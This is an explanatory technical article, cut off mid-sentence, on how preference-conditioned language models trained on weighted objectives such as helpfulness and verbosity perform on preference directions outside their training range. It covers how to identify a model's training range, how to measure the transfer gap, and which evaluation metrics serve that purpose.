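# How preference-aligned models perform on preferences they were not trained on

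## Preference directions and how a model is trained to follow them

A preference-aligned language model is one that its developers have adjusted, after its initial training on a large body of text, towards responses that people prefer. Most are trained towards a single general idea of a good response, but some take a stated trade-off between qualities, such as helpfulness against brevity, and fit each response to it. Users may ask such a model for any trade-off, but its developers can train it on only some of them, and whether good behaviour on those carries over to the rest is an open question for each model. The published evidence comes mostly from open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and from two or three qualities at a time, so it may not describe the largest current models.

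*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a request to summarize *Romeo and Juliet* as an example. A teacher preparing a class might send this request and want the most helpful summary possible, whatever its length. A theatregoer with two minutes before the play starts might send the same words and also want a helpful summary, but would like it less with every extra sentence.

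To train on wishes like these, developers use a second model, called a reward model or scorer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one score for each objective. An objective is a quality such as helpfulness or verbosity, and the scores together form the reward vector. Each user's wish becomes a preference direction, which is a list of weights, one per objective. The teacher's is (1, 0), which puts all the weight on helpfulness and none on verbosity. The theatregoer's might be (0.8, −0.6), where the minus sign means that verbosity counts against a response. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the products gives the weighted score. The best response for a user has the highest weighted score in that user's direction.

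Here are four possible summaries with invented scores out of 100:

| Summary | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Weighted score, teacher (1, 0) | Weighted score, theatregoer (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80 | 70 | 80 | 22 |
| Medium | 70 | 52 | 70 | 24.8 |
| Short | 65 | 30 | 65 | 34 |
| Padded | 60 | 55 | 60 | 15 |

For the theatregoer, the long summary scores 0.8 × 80 − 0.6 × 70 = 22 and the short one scores 0.8 × 65 − 0.6 × 30 = 34. A different summary scores highest for each of the two users, even though the scorer rated the texts only once.

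The padded summary is a bad answer for both of them, since the short one is more helpful and less verbose. The other three lie on the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs from which no objective can improve without another getting worse. For a whole model, a point on the front is a pair of average scores over many prompts. Weighted scores cannot reach every point on the front. The medium summary beats the short one only if the weight on helpfulness is more than 4.4 times the weight against verbosity, and it beats the long one only if that ratio is below 1.8, so no direction selects it. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses the standard term "supported" for the points that a weighted score can reach. Missing the medium summary matters less than it seems, because a model that gave the short summary two times in three and the long one otherwise would match the medium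 one's helpfulness on average, with less verbosity.

Researchers write directions in two ways. Wang and colleagues use a unit vector, so the squares of the weights sum to one. With two objectives, a single angle describes the direction, which is 0° for the teacher and about −37° for the theatregoer. The long and short summaries tie at about −21°. Lee and colleagues use weights that are never negative and sum to one, so brevity needs its own score. If brevity is 100 minus verbosity, the theatregoer's direction becomes roughly (0.57, 0.43) and ranks all responses exactly as before. In both notations, the effect of a weight depends on the scale of the scores. If a scorer spread its helpfulness ratings twice as widely, a helpfulness weight of 0.8 would have twice the effect.

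### Three ways to train on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest training method. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict each response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model fresh from its initial training that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. After fine-tuning, it answers the question. The model learns only from example responses, none of which is marked as worse than another. Developers can still train it to follow a preference direction by putting the direction in the prompt and pairing it with a response that scored well in that direction, as Wang and colleagues do in Directional Preference Alignment.

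Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a fine-tuned model. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a reward model on these choices to score responses. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person picks the first response depends only on the difference between the two scores. A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being picked, and a two-point lead means 88%. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm also penalizes the language model for drifting from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains that this penalty keeps the language model's responses similar to those the reward model can score accurately.

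Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, has the same goal as RLHF but uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. If r is the reward and β sets the strength of the drift penalty, the ideal model gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β). Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the ideal model's probability to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels. Developers can therefore replace the reward with an expression based on the language model's own probabilities and train directly on the comparisons. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected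 one, and the steps are largest where the model currently has the order wrong. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed collection of pairs, so it does not train on any preference missing from them.

### One fixed mixture, or the mixture as an input

To serve a stated trade-off, developers can replace RLHF's single score with the weighted score for one chosen direction and leave the rest of RLHF unchanged. The resulting model is fitted to one fixed mixture of objectives. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does the same for DPO. Its method takes pairs that people have compared on one objective, such as helpfulness, and corrects each comparison by the weighted difference in the other objectives' scores, so that training favours the more helpful response less when it is also the more harmful one. With either method, each new direction requires another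 training run and another copy of the model, so the Pareto front is a collection of models from which someone has to choose.

A preference-conditioned model is a single model that takes the direction as an input and adapts its response accordingly. The direction usually appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues begin the prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of the objectives and then the request. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts a numbered marker and a weight for each objective before the request. Instead of changing the prompt, *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) trains one small set of extra parameters per objective and adds these sets to a frozen base model in the proportions that the direction specifies.

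Reinforcement learning for such a model follows the same loop whatever the input. Each step draws a direction at random, has the model respond under it, uses it to compute the weighted score, and updates the model. Training maximizes the average weighted score over all the directions drawn, so rarely drawn directions have little effect on the average, however badly the model handles them.

A few models take target scores instead of weights, such as helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. Wang and colleagues object that a user can then request a combination of scores that no response can achieve, for example when asking for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, and the model may respond unpredictably. A direction avoids this problem because there is always a response with the highest weighted score among those the model can produce.

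He and colleagues use "alignment" only for optimizing towards one fixed preference, and call the ability to follow a stated preference "controllability". Both kinds of model can encounter preferences they were not trained on. For a model with a fixed preference, this happens whenever a user's weights differ from the developer's. For example, a summarizer trained on the teacher's direction still writes long summaries for the theatregoer, who cannot state a different preference. The problem is easier to miss in a model that follows stated preferences, because it responds fluently to any weights in the prompt, and the response doesn't show whether training ever used that direction.

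### Five changes behind one word

Suppose a developer trained the summarizer on four directions, 0°, −15°, −30° and −45°, each equally often. These directions and how often each occurred are the training range. Any other direction is unseen, and an unseen direction outside the range is off-distribution.

The mildest change is a new mixture between trained ones, such as −20°, which is what He and colleagues mean by "unseen preferences". Among the four summaries above, the one that ranks first at −20° also ranks first at a neighbouring trained angle, so the model has already been trained to produce it. With more candidates, a response might rank first only between the trained angles, but it would probably resemble the responses that rank first at those angles.

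A mixture beyond the trained range is harder. For example, a one-line summary with helpfulness 40 and verbosity 8 scores about 23 at −45°, the edge of the range, while the short summary scores about 25. At −60° the one-line summary scores higher, 13 to 7, so the model has to extrapolate to a response that training never ranked first. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a "preference coverage gap" as all the directions further than some small distance from every trained one. This gap can include directions within the trained range. If the developer had trained only at 0° and −45° and set the distance at 5°, −20° would fall in the gap.

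A user may also have an objective that was absent from training, such as wanting a funny summary from a model that was never trained on humour. A model that takes its objectives as text can at least be given this one, and Lee and colleagues try this by changing only the text in front of the prompt. A model with a set of extra parameters for each objective can't be given humour as an objective until someone trains another set.

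The result can also change if a different reward model scores the same objective. If a second reward model, fitted to other people's ratings, gives the short summary 45 for helpfulness instead of 65 and agrees with the first on everything else, the theatregoer's weighted score for that summary drops from 34 to 18, below the long summary's 22. The summary's text is unchanged, but the model that wrote it now appears to serve the theatregoer badly. Neither set of scores can show which reward model is closer to the theatregoer's own judgement.

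The last case is a new group of users. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers one previously unseen person, known only through a number of past choices, without assuming that this person's tastes come from the population behind the training data. Some new users differ only in how they weight the objectives, so a new mixture is enough for them. Others disagree about what an objective means. If drama students think a summary is helpful only when it quotes the verse, a helpfulness score based on other people's ratings is wrong for them, whatever the weights. Ordinary single-score training has a simpler version of this problem. Wang and colleagues describe three users, two of whom prefer one response while the third prefers a more concise one. A single scorer learns the majority's order, which is wrong for the third user.

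A model that does well under one of these changes may still do badly under another. It may handle every mixture between its trained ones but owe its high scores to quirks of the one scorer it was trained against, which a second scorer would reveal. It may keep its lead under a second scorer, but if the test used only trained directions, its performance at −60° remains unknown. A model that handles both a second scorer and untrained directions may still fail a group whose idea of helpfulness neither scorer captures. Readers of a claim that a model "generalizes to unseen preferences" therefore need to check which change was tested and what was held fixed.

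People who own or build such a model need to know the size of its transfer gap, which is how much further it falls short of the best achievable weighted score on unseen directions than on trained ones. Measuring the gap requires finding out which directions the developers trained on and then testing the model on others. The scorer also has to be checked on unseen directions, since its errors there can hide a gap or make one appear where none exists. If there is a gap, its cause has to be found before choosing a remedy. Some remedies change the training, such as using other directions or guarding against the worst case. Others apply at inference, such as sampling from nearby directions or combining separately trained models.

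## Finding out which preferences a model was trained on

The description "trained for diverse preferences" can apply to almost any training range. All the methods below are meant to let users choose between trade-offs. Most of the details come from a comparison by Lee and colleagues. He and colleagues describe Multi-Objective Control, and Wang and colleagues describe Directional Preference Alignment.

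| Method | Directions in training |
|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups (one model per objective, merged afterwards) | Only the extremes, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Multi-Objective Control | 11 mixtures in steps of 0.1, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) |
| Panacea | Every mixture, with the extremes more frequent than the rest |
| MO-ODPO (a multi-objective version of DPO) | Random mixtures, with the share of extreme ones tuned for each task |
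| Rewards-in-Context (target scores in the prompt) | Whatever combinations of scores the training data contained |
| Directional Preference Alignment | Angles from −45° to 0°, all equally likely |
| MAESTRO | Random mixtures that shift during training towards those the model handles worst |

With Rewarded Soups, every mixture a user can request is unseen. MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' own method, changes the frequencies from step to step, so finding the exact range requires a log of the training run.

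To find a training range, readers should look for the passage that explains how the developers drew directions during training, because abstracts, evaluation sections and usage instructions may give a different range. Directional Preference Alignment is a good example because Wang and colleagues explain the procedure in detail, other researchers later tested the released model, and the documents about it are inconsistent.

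### How Directional Preference Alignment works

Wang and colleagues first trained a reward model on two datasets. In HelpSteer, people had rated 37,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts for honesty, truthfulness, instruction-following, helpfulness and overall quality. The reward model scores any response from 0 to 100 on each of the ten attributes.

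The reward model has ten outputs, but the language model's training used only five of them. Wang and colleagues averaged UltraFeedback's instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness into one objective, which they call helpfulness, and took verbosity from HelpSteer as the other. The language model therefore never trained on a request such as "more correct but less complex". In an example from RLHFlow, the open-source project that hosts the released models, the reward model scores a nine-word list of synonyms for "beautiful". Combining the outputs as Wang and colleagues did gives the list 57.6 for helpfulness and 35.9 for verbosity.

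Wang and colleagues drew preference directions uniformly from angles between −45°, which rewards helpfulness and penalizes verbosity equally, and 0°, which rewards helpfulness alone. They saw no need for positive angles, which also reward length, because helpful responses already tend to be longer. This range includes the theatregoer's −37° but not the preference of a student who wants a long summary to revise from, which might be +20°.

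Training took four rounds. In rounds two to four, Wang and colleagues drew five directions for each prompt and had the previous round's model write 16 responses for each direction. They fine-tuned on the response with the highest weighted score in each direction, with the direction written into the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request. Every round restarted from the same fine-tuned model and used the half of the prompts that the previous round had not, so that the model could not repeat memorized responses.

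The first round needed another source of responses because no model could follow directions yet. Wang and colleagues trained a temporary model that takes target scores instead of weights, and used it to generate 80 responses per prompt for varied targets. In each round, about 15% of the fine-tuning data was original UltraFeedback responses, which help the model keep its earlier abilities.

Each half of the data held roughly 30,000 prompts, so five directions per prompt make about 150,000 draws a round. These are spread evenly over 45°, so they leave no noticeable gaps. RLHFlow's usage code also rounds each weight to a whole number out of 100, so the arc contains only 101 different pairs of weights. The training range is therefore evenly covered and stops abruptly at both ends.

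### A sign that changes within one paper

Later in the paper, Wang and colleagues report validating the model on ten directions spread evenly from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), or 0° to +45°. This range is the mirror image of the training arc. They kept both ranges in the version they published at a conference in August 2024.

The most likely explanation is that the validation text is missing a minus sign. The training passage gives the negative range as a formula, as limits on each weight and in words, and it argues against rewarding length. The paper's example prompt also subtracts verbosity. If so, all the validation directions lay inside the training arc, and the results don't show how the model performs on unseen directions. If the text is correct as printed, every validation direction except (1, 0) lay outside the arc, and the good results would be evidence of transfer.

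The model card only partly identifies the preferences the model was trained on. RLHFlow recommends a helpfulness weight between 71 and 100 and requires the squares of the two weights, as fractions of 100, to sum to one. Directions at +45° and −45° both meet these conditions. The card's worked example uses −15°, which supports the negative range. However, the project's README, RLHFlow's *Directional Preference Alignment* (2024), includes (0, 1), or verbosity alone, as an example direction. That direction is 90° from the nearest trained one, and its helpfulness weight of 0 is below the recommended minimum of 71.

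The documents also differ on the base model, which is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 in the card and another fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B in the README and the paper. The README lists UltraFeedback as the training data, but that dataset contains no directions. Wang and colleagues introduced them only when they selected responses.

When sources conflict like this, the passage describing training is more reliable than the evaluation text or the examples. Training code is better still, if the developers have released it, and the fine-tuning data is the best evidence. A reader can extract the weights from each system prompt in the data, convert them to angles and count how many fall in each degree, which gives the range of directions and how often each occurs. If only the model is available, a reader can run the same prompts at many angles and see where response length stops changing smoothly.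 This is weak evidence, because a model may extrapolate far beyond its training range.

### How far the test directions were from training

The angle between two unit vectors is the arccosine of their dot product. The distance from a direction to the training range is the smallest angle between it and any trained direction.

Mao and colleagues tested the released model at eight directions, from +10° to +45° in steps of 5°, to evaluate a method that samples from nearby directions at inference. The nearest trained direction to all eight is 0°, or (1, 0). For example, the direction at +10° is (0.9848, 0.1736). Its dot product with (1, 0) is 0.9848, and the arccosine of 0.9848 is 10°. The other distances also equal the angles, so the distances range from 10° to 45° and average 27.5°. All eight directions lie outside the training arc, and the furthest is 45° from its edge, which is also the width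 of the arc. A reader who took the training range from the validation paragraph would wrongly place all eight inside it.

He et al. also report results on "unseen preferences", but at much shorter distances from the trained ones. Their most widely spaced neighbouring trained mixtures, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), are about 11° apart as unit vectors, so no mixture is more than 6° from a trained one. They suggest that the model copes with preferences that differ significantly from the trained ones, but with two objectives and this grid, none of the mixtures they allow is that different.

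An angle also depends on what the axes measure. Mao and colleagues used the reward model's first output as helpfulness and its sixth as verbosity, but RLHFlow's list of the ten outputs has verbosity fifth and UltraFeedback's overall quality score sixth. On those axes, the list of synonyms scores 69.0 and 63.8 instead of 57.6 and 35.9. The distances above still hold for the directions in the prompts, but when Mao and colleagues picked the best response at "+45°", they were weighing helpfulness against overall quality.

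### How the coverage gap depends on the chosen angle

Mao and colleagues write the coverage gap as the set of all possible directions, V_user, minus every direction within a distance ε of the trained ones, V_train:

Gap = V_user \ N_ε(V_train)

The definition doesn't specify ε, and the answer depends heavily on its value. The table below applies the definition to Directional Preference Alignment. It includes only directions with a positive weight on helpfulness, which span 180°, because few users want an unhelpful response.

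| ε | Covered | In the gap | Test directions in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 45° | 135° | 8 of 8 |
| 5° | 55° | 125° | 8 of 8 |
| 10° | 65° | 115° | 7 of 8 |
| 20° | 85° | 95° | 5 of 8 |
| 30° | 105° | 75° | 3 of 8 |
| 45° | 135° | 45° | 0 of 8 |

Mao and colleagues treat all eight test directions as outside the training distribution, which requires an ε below 10°. But their sampling method counts directions up to 30° away as neighbours. If ε were 30°, only the last three test directions would be outside the distribution.

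A sensible ε is the largest angle by which the preference direction can turn while the best response stays nearly the same. Suppose a developer trained the summarizer from the previous section only at 0°, where the long summary ranks first. An ε of 25° would be too large because it would count −25° as covered, even though the short summary scores higher there, 46 to 43, and training always chose the long one.

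Mao and colleagues measured something close to this. They compared the weighted scores of responses from three models before and after rotating the direction. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98 to 0.99 after a 5° rotation and 0.93 to 0.96 after 10°. For this scorer and these two objectives, 5° is therefore easy to justify and 10° somewhat less so. Even when the correlation is high, the top response can change, because the best few responses to a prompt often have similar scores. Reporting the gap for several values of ε is safer than choosing one.

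### Why more objectives make coverage harder

He and colleagues could train on every mixture in steps of 0.1 because two objectives allow only 11. In general, building such a mixture means handing out ten tenths among k objectives. The number of ways to do this is the binomial coefficient C(k + 9, 10), which grows quickly:

| Objectives | Mixtures in steps of 0.1 | Mixtures with some weight on every objective |
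|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 1 |

About one round of Directional Preference Alignment, or 150,000 draws, would sample each of the 11 mixtures of two objectives more than 13,000 times, but each of the 92,378 mixtures of ten objectives fewer than twice on average. Only one of the ten-objective mixtures gives weight to all ten, at 0.1 each, so a user who cares a little about everything and slightly more about honesty has no exact match.

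A larger ε does not make up for this. Directions within 30° of a trained one make up a sixth of the circle with two objectives, 7% of the sphere with three, and about 0.03% with ten. These figures include negative weights, but the share also shrinks quickly if all weights must be positive.

Full coverage may be unnecessary if real users differ in only a few ways. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) assumes that a person's preferences vary along a small number of underlying dimensions, even when the list of possible preferences is long. Training would then need to cover only those dimensions. The paper's training range is a finite list of preference descriptors instead of weights, and an encoder turns each descriptor into a vector. Distances between these vectors depend on the encoder, so an ε chosen for angles between weights does not carry over. A developer who relies on the assumption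 that preferences have few dimensions should check it against the choices of the users the model will serve.

### Models that never saw a stated direction

Mao and colleagues gave the same prompts with numerical weights to two ordinary models: Zephyr-7B-Beta, which its developers trained with DPO, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which they used to represent supervised fine-tuning. Neither model's training used stated directions, so by the formal definition V_train is empty for both, and every direction is in the gap for any ε. Zephyr's developers and Wang and colleagues both used UltraFeedback and started from the same fine-tuned model, but only Wang and colleagues' method, Directional Preference Alignment, has a training arc. Knowing which dataset a model was trained on is therefore not enough to establish its training range.

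An ordinary DPO model is also trained on an implied preference, because the people or models that chose between responses in its data favoured some qualities over others. A reader can estimate the direction of this preference by scoring both responses in each pair on every objective and fitting weights that predict the choices. Suppose that a 10-point lead in helpfulness wins 80% of the time between equally verbose responses, and that a 10-point lead in verbosity wins 60% of the time between equally helpful ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of these choices are 1.39 and 0.41. The weights have the same ratio, so the direction is about (0.96, 0.28), or +16°.

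Real DPO models seem to lean the same way. In Wang and colleagues' example, a DPO model summarized *Romeo and Juliet* in 869 characters, while their own model used 140 at (0.8, −0.6). They also cite a finding that responses became 2.5 times as long over repeated rounds of DPO. The implied direction describes what the model does when a user states no preference, not how it responds to a stated one.

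Supervised fine-tuning data usually gives even less evidence of the developers' preferences, because it has no rejected responses. A reader can score the responses and see, for example, that most are long and helpful, but can't tell from the scores alone how much helpfulness the developers would have given up for brevity.

Both kinds of model were probably trained on requests such as "in one sentence" or "explain in detail", and they may treat a numerical weight as another such instruction. Mao and colleagues describe the supervised model this way. The models may then treat a verbosity weight of 71 as a request for a long response, without weighing length against helpfulness. For these two models, +45° is a stronger request for length than +10° but is no further from training, so a drop in quality between the two angles would not be evidence of a transfer gap.

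## Testing a model on preferences it was not trained on

A developer who knows the range of preferences a model was trained on can measure the transfer gap, which is the difference between the model's performance on trained and unseen preference directions under the same conditions. The developer chooses directions of both kinds, generates responses, scores them, works out what score was achievable in each direction, and compares the results.

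### Choosing directions and generating responses

The test for the summarizer trained at 0°, −15°, −30° and −45° should include directions between those angles, such as −20°, and beyond them, such as −60°. The two groups need separate averages, because a single average would hide a failure at −60°. A developer who has not started training can make the test harder by leaving a wider gap in the training angles, for example by omitting every angle between 0° and −45°.

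He et al. tested their model on four random sets of mixtures that were absent from training and saw no obvious drop in performance. Training had included both extremes, so every possible test mixture lay between trained ones, and they describe the test as one of interpolation. To test extrapolation, they would have had to keep the extremes out of training.

The test prompts should be new to the model for every preference direction, trained or held-out. If the trained directions are tested on training prompts and the held-out directions on new ones, the difference in performance mixes the effect of new directions with the effect of new prompts. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite texts on request and tested it on 64 source texts not used in training (*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*).

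The test also needs some responses generated without any stated direction, to separate what the model does by default from what the direction changes. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, makes a similar distinction for traits. It strengthens a trait by adjusting a model's internal activations step by step, while a judge model rates the trait from 0 to 100. A trait counts as "natural" if it scores at least 70 with no adjustment and gains at most 10 from it, and as "steerable" if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. Similarly, a summarizer that writes short summaries by default would score well for the theatregoer even if it ignored the weights in the prompt.

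Generation settings also affect scores. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with the multi-objective version of DPO and had them always choose the most probable next token. Some models trained on UltraFeedback wrote about 970 words on average, and more than 95% of their responses repeated a four-word sequence. Blocking repetition roughly halved the length of responses and raised the UltraFeedback models' scores by 0.10 to 0.15. That increase is larger than many of the differences between models that such tests aim to detect, such as the 0.07 gain in correctness from training on HelpSteer at one weight. Blocking repetition barely changed the HelpSteer models' scores, so a single fixed adjustment can't correct for the effect, and results should report length and repetition alongside the scores.

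A developer should score every response separately on each objective and store both the responses and the scores. The developer can then calculate the weighted score for any set of weights without running the scorer again, and can later score the same responses with a second reward model.

### What score was achievable

Some trade-offs score low for any model, so a low weighted score is not evidence of a transfer gap. The table below uses the scores from the earlier sections for the long, short and one-line summaries, on the assumption that the summarizer writes the long summary at 0° and the short one in the other directions shown.

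| Direction | In training? | Model's score | Best achievable | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Yes | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0 |
| −30° | Yes | 41.3 | 41.3 | 0 |
| −45° | Yes | 24.7 | 24.7 | 0 |
| −20° | No, between | 50.8 | 51.2 | 0.4 |
| −60° | No, beyond | 6.5 | 13.1 | 6.5 |

The model scores as high as possible in every trained direction, but its score falls from 80 to 24.7 across them because the highest possible score drops as verbosity is penalized more heavily. Since the model has no shortfall in the trained directions, its transfer gap is simply its shortfall in the untrained ones, which is 0.4 points at −20° and 6.5 at −60°. A model that fell 6.5 points short in every direction would be worse but would have no transfer gap.

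In practice nobody knows the best achievable score, so the test needs a reference. The most direct one is a model trained for the test direction alone. Tsoi and Dönmez used this design to evaluate ways of reusing existing models that need less compute. They had models trained at weights 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and trained further models at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to serve as references. Training such references takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues needed 11 training runs to cover 11 mixtures of two objectives, which took 102 GPU hours, compared with 9 GPU hours for their single preference-conditioned model.

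The best of many samples is a reference that takes less compute. The developer samples, say, 128 responses for the same prompt and direction and keeps the one with the highest weighted score. This shows what the model can produce but rarely does. Chang and colleagues found that doubling the number of samples lowered the median error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by at most 0.031, on a scale where random targets gave an error of 0.77.

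Both references can be too low. In the same study, reinforcement learning reduced the average error on a simpler version of the task to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 samples before training. Lee and colleagues' single model matched or beat the models trained for one mixture each. A low reference is most misleading when it is lower in unseen directions than in trained ones. If the summarizer almost never writes one-line summaries, the best of its own 128 samples at −60° will probably be another short summary rather than a one-line one, and the results will not include the 6.5-point shortfall. To reduce this risk, the reference for each direction can be the highest score reached by samples from several models, or by a few models trained at the most distant test directions.

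Differences between shortfalls also need a margin of error. Tsoi and Dönmez resampled their test prompts to get confidence intervals, which show how much a result depends on the choice of prompts. They trained each model only once, so the intervals don't show how much the result would change with another training run. Lee and colleagues report averages and spreads over five runs.

### Four metrics and what they hide

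Papers on preference-conditioned models usually summarize the scores for all tested directions with one or more of four metrics, all of which Lee and colleagues define.

**Hypervolume** is the size of the region that the model's average scores cover, measured from a chosen reference point. With two objectives, each pair of average scores is the upper right corner of a rectangle whose lower left corner is the reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

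**Inner product** is the weighted score averaged over the tested directions.

**Minimum weighted score** is the weighted score in the direction where it is lowest.

The **preference gap** is the highest weighted score minus the lowest. It differs from the transfer gap because it doesn't use a reference or distinguish trained directions from unseen ones.

Suppose two models receive three requests for how to weight two objectives, (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Model A's average scores on the two objectives are (8, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 8), and model B's are (9, 2), (6.5, 6) and (6.5, 6). Measured from (0, 0), A's hypervolume is 2 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 44, and B's is 6.5 × 6 + 2.5 × 2 = 44. On the last request, which asks only for the second objective, A scores 8 on that objective and B scores 6.

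The table adds two models. One is A with its first and last responses swapped, so each of those users gets what the other wanted. The second model ignores the request and always scores (6, 6).

| Model | Hypervolume | Inner product | Minimum weighted score | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 7.33 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 44 | 7.08 | 6 | 3 |
| A, swapped | 44 | 3.33 | 2 | 4 |
| Always (6, 6) | 36 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

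Hypervolume is the same for A and its swapped version because the calculation doesn't use the requests. Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. B's is larger when measured from (1, 1), 30 to 29, but A's is larger when measured from (−2, −2), 80 to 78. Lee and colleagues set the point slightly below the lowest score on each objective across all the methods they compare, so adding one poor method could change every hypervolume in the comparison. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable.

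The inner product detects the swap, but because it is an average, it can hide poor performance in one direction. In Lee and colleagues' summarization experiment, with summary quality and faithfulness as objectives, the Panacea method had the highest inner product of five methods, 0.67, but also the lowest hypervolume, the lowest minimum weighted score and the widest preference gap.

A and B both have a minimum weighted score of 6. A scores lowest on the balanced request, where B scores only 6.25, so the trade-off itself may be hard. B scores lowest on the last request, where A scores 8, so a higher score is possible. The model that ignores the request has the best preference gap, which is why Lee and colleagues warn against interpreting that metric on its own.

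The calculation from the previous table shows what these numbers leave out. Suppose that (0, 1) was the only request absent from training, and that the reference for each request is the better of the two models. A falls short of the reference by 1 and 0.25 on the trained requests, an average of 0.625, and matches it on the unseen one. B matches the reference on the trained requests and falls short by 2 on the unseen one. B therefore has a transfer gap of 2, and A has none.

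He and colleagues also check the order of the responses with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when the balance of scores follows the order of the requests exactly and −1 when it follows the reverse order. Tau would detect A's swap, but it measures only order, so a model whose responses barely change can still reach 1 if they change in the right order. On humour and helpfulness, three of the methods they compared had a tau of 1.00 but hypervolumes of 14.2, 6.8 and 6.1.

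### Why a win rate does not measure the gap

Papers also often report a win rate, the share of prompts on which one method's response beats another's. Suppose a new sampling method, such as choosing among responses to nearby directions as Mao and colleagues do, beats ordinary sampling on 60% of prompts at −60°. If it also wins 60% at −30°, it improves responses in general and may leave the transfer gap unchanged. If it wins only 50% at −30°, it helps more on the unseen direction, but the size of the remaining gap is still unknown, because both methods might be writing short summaries at −60° when the one-line summary would score twice as much.

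A win rate also ignores margins. A method that wins six comparisons by half a point each and loses four by five points each has a 60% win rate, but its average score is 1.7 points lower than the other method's. Comparing average scores accounts for margins but does not solve the first problem. He and colleagues show that their model beats Rewards-in-Context on most unseen mixtures, which is good evidence that theirs is the better of the two. Measuring how much either model loses on unseen mixtures would require a reference at those mixtures.

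### Judge models and human raters

Besides reward models, researchers use judge models, which are general-purpose language models that grade responses against written criteria. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for following several preferences at once on 945 requests, each with four equally weighted preferences such as a style or a level of detail. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each response from 1 to 5 on every preference. When GPT-4o judged a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, listing the preferences in the prompt gave an average rating of 3.07, and the lowest of the four ratings averaged 2.00. A method that adjusts the model's word probabilities did worse on average, at 2.78, but better on the lowest rating, at 2.11. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the average rating or the lowest rating matters more.

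Judge models are more reliable when they rate one objective at a time. If a judge has to decide which response is better for someone who wants "80% helpfulness and 20% brevity", its choice depends on how it interprets the percentages and may not match the weighted score. Some objectives don't need a judge. For example, a word count measures length exactly, whereas a judge may favour longer responses without being told to. Two judge models can share this bias, so a judge's agreement with people is stronger evidence of its accuracy than its agreement with another judge.

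Before relying on a judge, a developer should compare it with human raters, and the human raters with each other. If two raters agree on 80% of pairs of responses and the judge agrees with each of them on 78%, the judge is almost as consistent with a person as another person is. The comparison has to cover unseen directions too. If the judge's agreement with people falls to 60% at −60° while the raters still agree with each other on 80%, an apparent transfer gap there may come from the judge. If the raters' agreement also falls to 60%, the responses may be nearly equal in quality or the criteria may be unclear, and a better judge would not help.

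The test should record each rater's scores separately, because a majority vote hides why raters disagree. Raters who score helpfulness and brevity the same way but choose different responses overall probably weight the two objectives differently, whereas raters whose helpfulness scores differ disagree about what counts as helpful.

Users' opinions are evidence about a setting only if the setting works. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a set of user studies on AI flattery, used different system prompts to create four versions of an assistant from GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from an objective one to one that put agreement with the user above accuracy. Besides the tests with users, the design included published benchmarks to check that each version behaved as intended. Without such a check, if users notice no difference between two versions, it is unclear whether they missed a difference or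 there was none.

### Miscalibration and side effects

Users often want a certain amount of a quality. Someone who asks for a slightly more formal letter doesn't want the most formal letter possible. A weighted score treats more of a wanted quality as better, so work on steerability, a model's ability to satisfy a wide range of specific requests, instead measures how far the result is from what was requested.

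Chang and colleagues do this for requests to rewrite a text. They measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas, so that errors come from the model and not from a learned scorer, and put each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that a text has difficulty 0.3 and formality 0.3, and that the user wants difficulty 0.7 and no other change. The model returns a text with difficulty 0.5 and formality 0.6. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the request and the result, √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36. It has two components:

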